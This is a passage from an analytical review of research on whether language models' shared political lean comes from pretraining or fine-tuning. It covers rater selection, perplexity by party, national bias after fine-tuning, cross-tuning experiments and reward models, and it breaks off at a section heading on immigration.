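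Companies also choose raters in ways that may narrow the range of opinion. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, for GPT-3, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another 76% of the time. This presumably removed careless raters, but it could also have removed people whose politics differed from the majority's.

Raters' politics affect some judgements. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on toxicity or helpfulness. The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on each group's ratings, and those trained on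 liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness. They didn't measure the models' political lean, so the study doesn't show whether liberal raters produce liberal models.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate classifiers on how Republicans, Democrats and independents labeled online comments on news about LGBTQ+ people. The classifiers disagreed with one another, but less than the people had. Language models without this training matched the Democrats' and independents' labels about equally well and the Republicans' less well.

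Who the raters are also matters beyond politics. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, selected 145 raters from a larger pool to match the American population on seven attributes, including religion, education and age but not political party. A representative group of Americans had drawn up 75 principles, and models trained on the panel's preferences came closer to these principles than models trained on the full pool's preferences.

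Sana and colleagues note that rater pools are typically convenience samples and that public preference datasets rarely describe the raters in detail. It is plausible that several commercial companies' raters lean the same way, but no public data on those raters show this.

Similar instructions could have the same effect as similar raters. Many developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, a formula that Anthropic researchers popularised. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Liberals emphasise avoiding harm and treating people fairly, while the formula leaves out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. He argues that honesty also makes models lean left, because the far right more often rejects the scientific consensus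 on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.

This would explain why companies converge without any political intent, but "must" is too strong. The companies' goals aren't always as narrow as Hagendorff suggests, since Anthropic also trains Claude to respect traditional values. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left in role-played conversations, but Grok's average was slightly right of centre and statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The politics of a rule against harm also depend on what counts as harm. A developer who counted abortion as harm to an unborn child would get a different model from the same rule. The rule can therefore produce a shared lean only if the companies or their raters interpret harm in similar ways.

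### Training for truthfulness

Honesty is easier to test, because researchers can train a model on facts unrelated to politics. In the second part of their 2024 study, Fulay and colleagues did this by training Pythia base models of three sizes as reward models that score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: general questions that often lead models to common errors, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods that other models had written. They found that about 2% of the first dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, and removed that content.

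They then gave the 12 resulting reward models the same pairs of political statements as before. Eleven scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Exler and colleagues later found that larger finished assistants also tended to lean further left.

One possible reason is that the datasets are subtly slanted. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, says Fulay's findings suggest that even datasets chosen as standards of objectivity may not be fully objective. The researchers looked for differences in style by training a much simpler model that considered only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but its scores had no clear relationship to the larger models' scores on the other three datasets.

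The political statements could also be slanted. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and because it leans left, it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more reasonable. That would skew the result regardless of which facts the reward models were trained on.

The results by topic don't closely fit another explanation, that left-leaning claims are more often accurate and the models learned to recognise this. That explanation works well for climate change, where one side more often rejects the scientific evidence. But when the published regression coefficients are combined, left-leaning statements scored only about 0.07 higher on climate change, compared with about 0.23 higher on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 higher.

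If a commitment to accuracy fully explained the lean, statements that models make up shouldn't lean left. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article. They then picked out sentences in the answers that the article didn't support. A classifier labelled 64–70% of each model's unsupported sentences as left-leaning. The figure was still 63% when the article came from a right-leaning source.

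This is evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive. A sentence can be true even if the article doesn't support it. The classifier also had to label every sentence left or right, so the result would be the same if it tended to label neutral sentences as left-leaning.

The remaining possibility is that the base model already associates truth with left-leaning opinion. If careful factual writing and left-leaning views often appear in the same publications, a base model could learn to connect the two, and rewarding it for one would also strengthen the other. Graham and colleagues' experiment makes this more plausible, since training GPT-4.1 on economics also changed its views on subjects that the training data didn't cover. The model must already have linked those opinions, though it could have learned the links during its earlier fine-tuning.

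We can't tell from Fulay and colleagues' design whether the association comes from pretraining or from a slant in the datasets, because all 12 of their reward models started from Pythia models trained on the same web-based corpus. If it does come from pretraining, companies that train for truthfulness would bring out a lean that their base models already had, and their shared ingredient would be the web text.

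## Whether the bias is present before fine-tuning

Base models should already have the shared lean if it comes from web text, but not if fine-tuning creates it, whether at each company separately or through shared ingredients. This is hard to test because a base model continues text instead of answering questions. Researchers have had to find other ways to measure what it favours, and their methods give conflicting results.

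### What a neutral score means

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested how consistently more than thirty open models answer survey questions about values, such as whether having children is a duty to society. They wrote 5,760 versions of each question by combining all 120 orders of its five possible answers with eight languages and small changes of format. They then measured how often each model gave its most common answer, which would be about 20% of the time for a model answering at random.

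On the ten questions that every model received, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.7% and its base version 27.6%. Google's Gemma 2 27B base model scored 20.9%. The base models' answers depended mostly on the order of the options. Five equally likely answers carry 2.32 bits of uncertainty. For the Llama base model, knowing the order removed 0.93 bits and knowing the language removed 0.015. For the fine-tuned version, knowing the order removed 0.20 bits and knowing the language removed 0.24.

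A model that chooses by position will look politically moderate when its answers are averaged over all 120 orders of the five options. If it always picks the first option, it chooses each answer, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", 24 times, so its average is exactly in the centre regardless of its politics.

Larger base models don't necessarily match people's survey answers better. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger base models tended to spread their answers more evenly over the options, regardless of how Americans had answered the same question.

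Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base models were the steadiest in Labat and colleagues' test, with 40.0% for the largest. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used earlier fine-tuned Qwen models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. This may explain their steadiness. As with OLMo 3, a bias in such a base model could have come from another model's fine-tuning.

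*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), the first large comparison of base and conversational models, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series, ten times each. On the Political Compass, where each axis runs from −10 to 10, the conversational models averaged −3.7 economically and −4.2 socially. The base models scored close to the centre on most tests, but their results were mostly indistinguishable from those of a program that picked answers at random, so they are weak evidence that the bias is absent before fine-tuning.

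Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive, although at face value they point to fine-tuning as the source of the lean. The base models' replies were unusable 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the conversational models, and even the usable ones were hard to interpret. Rozado checked a sample of the automatic labels by hand and agreed with 56% of those for base models, compared with 93% for conversational models. Rozado also pointed out that a central score can come from moderate views or from a jumble of left and right answers that cancel out, and the base models' answers looked like the latter.

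### Giving a base model examples to follow

Researchers can get usable answers by making the questionnaire look like a document that the model can continue. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models 60 yes-or-no questions and one Swiss politician's answers, then had them predict the politician's answer to one more. After 60 examples, a base model nearly always continues with "yes" or "no". The researchers repeated this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament and seven statements about values. They defined bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes.

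Fine-tuning changed most of these biases moderately, but it reversed a few. The clearest reversal was on the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. Llama 3.1 70B's bias went from +21.0 percentage points before fine-tuning to −26.5 after, and the 8B version changed similarly.

The underlying probabilities suggest that fine-tuning replaced the base model's uncertainty with a firm "no", rather than turning a conservative model into a progressive one, as this result seems to show. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, which puts the base model's average probability of "yes" at about 51%, close to an even split, and the fine-tuned model's at about 3%.

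The base model predicted 82% of the politicians' answers on redistribution correctly, while always giving the majority's answer would have scored 52%. It had evidently learned which opinions go together. Across the seven statements, though, Haller and colleagues found no systematic lean to the left or right in any model except GPT-3.5.

That is weaker evidence against a lean in base models than it seems. The method tests how well a model imitates particular politicians, so a model that imitates them all accurately will show no bias, even if it leans left when nobody tells it whom to imitate. The largest fine-tuned Llama, with 405 billion weights, had an average bias of only 5 points. The examples also didn't help OLMo's base version, which answered "no" for every politician and statement.

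### Letting a base model write

Other researchers have studied what base models write instead of how they answer questions. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, compared six base models with 20 conversational ones. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures.

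Rozado measured the lean of this writing in three ways. The first compared its vocabulary with speeches in the US Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. For the second, GPT-4o mini labelled the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated how positive the texts were about left-wing and right-wing figures. On all three measures, the base models leaned left, but much less than the conversational models. On questionnaires, the base models again scored near the centre, although Rozado had preceded each one with neutral examples of answered questions.

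Agreement between three measures is better evidence than a single questionnaire, but two of them may themselves be slanted. Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. The requests for recommendations, such as how the United States could refine its policies on a topic, also invite proposals for government action, which GPT-4o mini may tend to label left-leaning. The ratings of public figures avoid both problems, though a language model also produced those ratings.

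It is also hard to tell how much weaker the base models' lean is. If 40% of a base model's texts are incoherent and score as neutral, and the rest lean exactly as far left as a conversational model's, its average lean will be 60% as large. Rozado acknowledges that the apparent increase after fine-tuning could be an artefact of this. The direction of the base models' lean is more believable than its size, because random noise can shrink or hide a lean but shouldn't create one that points the same way on every measure.

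Rozado suggests that pretraining data may lean left because journalists and academics tend to be left of centre, but adds that their writing is probably a small part of the data.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment and described access to abortion as a right. It described the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own terms and referred to the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". The fine-tuned model usually gave a neutral description or listed arguments on both sides.

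Earlier work had found a direction in the fine-tuned model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that separated tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Tam also calculated how far each of the 84 openings lay along this direction. The standard deviation of these scores was 0.235 in the base model and 0.070 in the fine-tuned one. Tam concludes that fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of partisanship in place but stops it from determining the output. However, the direction came from the fine-tuned model, and Tam cautions that a base model's position along it can't be read as left or right.

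The completions suggest that a base model produces a range of viewpoints more than it expresses one of its own. To measure an average lean, a researcher would have to sample many continuations of each opening and label their stances. Even then, the result would depend on the openings, because a set that mentioned conservative think tanks more often would make the same model look more conservative.

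Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer. That would explain the questionnaire results, but not those of *IssueBench*, where Llama 3.1 and other fine-tuned models leaned left in free writing.

### Which parties' texts models predict best

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, used a method that needs no answers at all. They gave models texts by political parties and measured how well the models predicted them. Their main measure was perplexity:

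PPL(*t*) = 2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ P(*t*)),

where *t* is a text of *L* tokens and P(*t*) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the text costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, and its perplexity is 2² = 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

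Comparing how easily a model predicts different parties' texts works equally well on base and fine-tuned models. Lerner and Yvon tested five pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on party programmes, debates in national parliaments and speeches from the European Parliament, in a total of 37 languages. For the programmes and national debates, they chose texts of similar length across parties, since models predict longer texts more easily.

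In most languages, how well a model predicted a text depended significantly on which party the text came from. Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families in each of ten languages by bits per character, a measure similar to perplexity, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model, while nationalist and radical right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives usually came second, with 2.4 to 3.1, ahead of liberals and parties further left.

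The European Parliament results show even more clearly that the pattern doesn't run from left to right. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity for each group, ordered roughly from left to right.

| Group in the European Parliament, 2009–2011 | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| United Left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Liberals | 20.6 | 23.8 |
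| European People's Party (centre-right) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Fine-tuning raised every group's perplexity by about 15% and barely changed how the groups ranked. Across the groups, the correlation between base and fine-tuned perplexities was 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning hardly affects it.

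This is convincing evidence about prediction, but a model can predict a party's texts well without being biased toward the party. A speech may be easy to predict because it is formulaic or because the training corpus contains many like it. The Socialists and the European People's Party were the two largest groups in that parliament, so they probably produced more of the training text. Lerner and Yvon also note that the test texts may have been in the training data.

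The Greens are the best counterexample to the idea that low perplexity means agreement. Lerner and Yvon recount an early study in which ChatGPT's answers to German and Dutch voting-advice questions matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. Yet every model in the perplexity study predicted the Greens' speeches worse than those of the Eurosceptic group. The comparison involves different models and texts, so it isn't decisive, but it makes perplexity hard to read as a measure of political lean.

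The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning than it appears. Gemma's perplexities roughly quadrupled during fine-tuning (from 36.5 to 157.3 for the Socialists, for example), yet the correlation was still 0.97. A model can evidently change a great deal without changing which party's speeches are hardest to predict. Perplexity was also measured on the speeches without a user's request, whereas fine-tuning mainly trains models to respond to requests. A company could train a model to argue for open borders in every conversation without much affecting how well it predicts a speech on another subject, such as fisheries.

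Lerner and Yvon found that political groups whose speeches had higher perplexity tended to get worse translations of those speeches from the fine-tuned models. With the original speech as context, the rank correlation between perplexity and one measure of translation quality was between −0.64 and −0.95, though with only eight groups. Pretraining is probably the main reason some parties get worse translations. But this bias favours the mainstream over smaller groups, which is different from the left lean that chatbots share.

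A researcher could measure stance this way by comparing sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "The government should cut the minimum wage". The sentences would have nearly the same subject, style and length, but the model might still favour the more common word.

### Taking sides between countries

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the strongest claim that bias comes from fine-tuning, though it tested national bias instead of left-right politics. It used seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models, each pair from a different company. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, then chose which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. The researchers filled in the accounts with 28 pairs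 of real countries.

Bladon and Bent avoided several of the problems with questionnaires. They read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so the model didn't have to write a coherent answer. They averaged over both orders of the countries to cancel any preference for a letter. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, since a model that really favours China should name China for one question and its opponent for the other. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations.

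The score is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing China to that of choosing its opponent. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The table gives scores for English prompts. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published average and range of the shifts.

| Model | Company | Base | Fine-tuned | Shift |
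|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta (US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | Google (US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |

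Most of the base models were near neutral. After fine-tuning, all three Western models were less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias originates in fine-tuning.

Qwen changed the most. Its base model scored −0.15, which corresponds to choosing China about 46% of the time, and its final score was +2.91, or about 95%. This shift of 3.06 multiplies the odds of choosing China by *e*^3.06, or about 21. Bladon and Bent call it an 18× shift, but 18 is *e*^2.91, which ignores the base model's slightly negative score.

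The evidence that this happens across companies is weaker. Six of seven models shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent expected from the company's home region. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 0.125, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A t-test, which also uses the size of the shifts, gives *p* = 0.032.

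The t-test depends on two doubtful models. Unlike the other base models, GLM's was already strongly biased against China. Fine-tuning made its scores for different countries more alike, whereas every other model's scores spread out. Bladon and Bent suspect that the supposed base model had already been trained on instructions. They exclude it when they call base models near-neutral but include it in the test across companies. Repeating the t-test without GLM gives a *p* of about 0.07.

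The other doubtful model is Mistral. Its base version gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score describes answers it would almost never give. Even the fine-tuned version reached only 0.09 in English. Without both GLM and Mistral, *p* is about 0.17. Five models are too few to settle the matter. The general claim rests on a small and uneven sample, though the result for Qwen is strong by itself.

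A shift against China is also different from a shift towards the company's own country. The fine-tuned Mistral, made by a French company, disfavoured France when prompted in English, scoring −1.46, but its score rose to +0.45 when prompted in French. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score was not significantly different from zero, and Yi's and GLM's were negative.

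Other checks suggest Qwen's bias is real but more limited than the main figure implies. Instructing the model to be neutral reduced the bias by about half. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", so it wasn't just repeating facts about real states. But when Bladon and Bent had Qwen explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China almost exactly as often as the opposing country. It tended to choose whichever country was labelled B and write a justification for it. The probabilities at the point of choice still showed a smaller preference for China, of +0.84.

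It is harder to tell whether the base models were neutral. Six of the seven gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of at least 0.99, so they followed the answer format, but a model can do that without understanding the dispute. A base model that always gives "A" the higher probability would pass this check, and averaging over both orders of the options would then give it a neutral score, as with Labat and colleagues' questions.

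Bladon and Bent reply that the test works on the Qwen family because it detects a large bias in the fine-tuned Qwen, but this shows only that it works on the fine-tuned version. The filter for consistent scenarios doesn't show that the test works on base models either. A scenario could pass if all the fine-tuned models reversed their answers as expected, even if the base models did so less than half the time. A better check would be whether base models distinguish the country that started a dispute from the one that responded. If they do, a neutral score between countries is much stronger evidence that they don't favor one.

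Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out hidden biases in the base models, and that part of fine-tuning's effect may be to make an existing bias measurable. They also can't tell which stage of fine-tuning is responsible, or whether any company intended the result.

### How these findings fit together

Lerner and Yvon attribute the bias they found to pretraining, and Bladon and Bent attribute theirs to fine-tuning. Both could be right, because they studied different biases. How well a model predicts a party's speeches depends on the text it was pretrained on, while its choice of which country to favor in an invented dispute depends more on how it was trained to answer.

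National bias is also weak evidence of what models have in common. When Alibaba's model shifts towards China and Meta's shifts away, the shifts add to the provider-specific components and largely cancel in the shared component. In Bladon and Bent's data, the average shift towards the expected side was 1.16, but the seven shifts average only about +0.15 when measured as favourability to China. On this measure, fine-tuning pushed companies' models apart but barely changed their average.

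Bladon and Bent's result shows that fine-tuning can create a political bias that is weak or absent in the base model, but it doesn't explain why models from different providers share a left lean.

The evidence on whether base models already lean left is mixed. Rozado found a mild left lean in their writing but none on questionnaires, Haller and colleagues found no consistent lean, and Tam's examples went both ways. Ceron and colleagues' base models mostly favoured the same policies as their training documents, though Pythia did so less reliably. These results make a weak left lean more likely than none, but they don't show whether it is large enough to explain the lean of finished chatbots.

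Fine-tuning could also bring out a political lean that the base model learned from web text, as Rozado suggests. This may happen when companies train models to be truthful. A base model can imitate many kinds of writers, but fine-tuning makes it write mostly like one kind, a polite and well-informed assistant. People who write that way on the web may tend to lean left.

This would explain why base models look inconsistent and chatbots from different companies look alike. It also fits a pattern that Labat and colleagues found in their seven steadiest models, all fine-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. In every language, these models agreed almost completely that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that men have no greater right than women to scarce jobs. On work and family duties, their answers often changed with the language. Labat and colleagues suggest that training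 models to be harmless may have kept their answers the same across languages on the first group of topics but not on the second. But web text that is more uniform on the first group could produce the same pattern.

Some of the apparent lean may also come from models adapting their answers to the asker, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue, and base models seem to do little of this. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested whether cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' choices. In four of five families, the base model changed its choice only 0.2–4% as often as the fine-tuned one. That part of the lean would therefore barely show before fine-tuning, even if the model had already learned from web text what the asker probably wants to hear.

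In either case, the lean would require both stages of training, and testing base models alone could not attribute it to either one. Researchers would have to vary one stage while holding the other constant, for example by giving different base models the same fine-tuning.

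## Whether the bias follows the base model or the fine-tuning data

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two finished models with different biases and fine-tuned the base model of each on the other's fine-tuning data. A bias from pretraining should stay with the base model, while a bias from fine-tuning should move with the data.

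### How to read a swap

The smallest swap needs two base models, A and B, and two fine-tuning datasets, X and Y. Researchers fine-tune each base model on each dataset, which gives four models, and keep the other settings as similar as they can. They repeat every run with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so differences between seeds show how much a score varies by luck. All the models then take the same test, and the researchers can split each score into four parts:

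score = *m* + base effect + data effect + remainder

Here *m* is the average of all four models. The base effect is the average of the two models built on one base, minus *m*. The data effect is the average of the two models trained on one dataset, minus *m*. The remainder is whatever these three terms don't account for, for example when a dataset changes one base model more than the other.

The scores in this table are invented. They measure left lean on a scale from 0 (none) to 1.

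| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Base B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.425 |

The base effect is ±0.025, because base A's average is 0.025 above 0.425 and base B's is 0.025 below it. The data effect is ±0.05, and the remainder is zero in every cell. For example, base A with dataset X scores 0.425 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.50.

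Suppose one company sells base A fine-tuned on X, which scores 0.50, and another sells base B fine-tuned on Y, which scores 0.35. Only by also testing the two swapped models (A on Y and B on X) can we tell that the base models account for 0.05 of the 0.15 gap and the fine-tuning data for 0.10. But the swap does not explain why all four models lean left. Their average score, 0.425, is much larger than any of the differences between them. This shared lean could come from something the base models have in common, something the datasets have in common, or the test itself.

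### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For instance, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. None of the 32 biases they tested is political, though a few, such as stereotyping, are social.

They chose OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B because both have published training data and because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One of these was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the usual human error, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50 after fine-tuning.

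OLMo's fine-tuning data was Tulu 2, a curated set of conversations. T5's was Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu 2's size. They then fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

Most of the biases were tested in 200 workplace scenarios, each with five variations. In each variation, the model answered a neutral question and a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the neutral question was what share of some equipment to allocate to a new project. In the other version, the model was first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score measures how far the second answer moved from the first in the expected direction.

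Each model had a list of 32 scores. Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score to test whether these lists were more similar among models with the same base or among models with the same fine-tuning data. If *a* is a model's average distance from the other models in its group and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The silhouette is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap.

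Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that looked for the best two groups without knowing how the models had been trained also reached 0.104. When the team compared models on 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for fine-tuning data. Both were statistically significant this time, so the fine-tuning data had some effect too.

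These silhouette scores are all low. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different bases (a distance of 1.18 against 1.33), and models with the same fine-tuning data were about 4% closer together than models with different data.

The published scores for single biases are more informative. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
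|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The framing effect and belief bias clearly follow the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, clearly follows the fine-tuning data. In-group bias follows neither, and all four averages are positive.

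Applying the formula to all 32 biases and adding up the squared effects gives a rough split of the variation between the four averaged models. The base model accounts for about 45%, the data for about 30%, and the remainder term for about 25%. Random variation between seeds inflates all three figures, and it can be large. T5 fine-tuned on Flan, for instance, had in-group scores of −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. After subtracting the variation that the seeds alone would produce, the base effect is about twice the data effect. This supports the team's conclusion that pretraining matters more, but by a smaller margin than the silhouettes suggest.

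The fine-tuning method may also have made the base models' influence look stronger. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. On a standard knowledge test, the new models recovered at least 85% of the improvement that the original fine-tuning had produced, but their average bias scores had correlations of only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original fine-tuned models.

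The team therefore repeated the comparison on six models that other groups had fine-tuned by adjusting all the weights. Three started from Meta's Llama 2 and three from Mistral 7B, and each was fine-tuned on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. This makes it less likely that LoRA caused the original result, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping could arise by chance one time in ten.

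T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so the base effect attributed to "pretraining" includes all three differences.

### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

A reward model, which scores answers during preference optimisation, usually starts as a copy of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the reward model keeps some of the language model's values after training on human preferences.

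In one experiment, ten leading open reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, scored one-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions were about the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already sorted the words into agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

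When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43).

Different developers had trained these ten models on different data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They built reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings, and saved them every 1,000 steps. With a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing and was still present when training ended.

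Training on more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a second collection, and they estimate that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 or more. The choice of collection had little effect.

That figure doesn't hold in every case. When the team added a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the new model preferred communion words even more than Gemma's did, and its gap from the other two did not close after training on 100,000 preferences. Another group's reward models, also built on Llama and Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 preferences. That group's training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

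The controlled experiment started from finished assistants that Meta and Google had already fine-tuned, so on its own it can't separate the effects of the companies' web text from those of their fine-tuning. To address this, Christian and colleagues tested the base models, measuring how probable each word was as an answer. They found that the same split between agency and communion was already present, although they checked only one base model from each family.

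They also compared the finished assistants word by word, using

½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that a Gemma model gives to a word and *q* is the probability that a Llama model gives to it. The first factor makes the result small for words that neither model would say. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap usually grew with model size.

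Two companies that buy the same preference data but build their reward models from their own base models will get different reward models, so the shared data will do less to make their assistants alike than one might expect. Pythia may also be the source of the left lean in reward models trained for truthfulness, since all of them started from it.

But a preference for agency or communion isn't a political lean. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values. When the question was about the best thing, Llama's reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma's did, and care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. Each family favoured some values associated with liberals and some associated with conservatives.

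In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in assistants. They tested all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets and two training methods (DPO and PPO). Each model chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that the speaker privately rated from one to five stars. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind.

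Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, regardless of the fine-tuning dataset and method. The dataset had a smaller effect, in the expected direction. Training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthful and useful answers, made both models more informative than training on HH-RLHF did. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset that also rewards harmlessness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge.

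The exception was PPO, under which all four combinations moved to about 0.7 on a measure of how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear. This may be because Murthy and colleagues used a single reward model for all the PPO runs. If so, it is a small example of a shared training component making different models more alike. The starting models had also already been trained as assistants, so the study has the same weakness as Christian and colleagues' controlled experiment, and it lacks their check on the base models.

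### Stances on immigration

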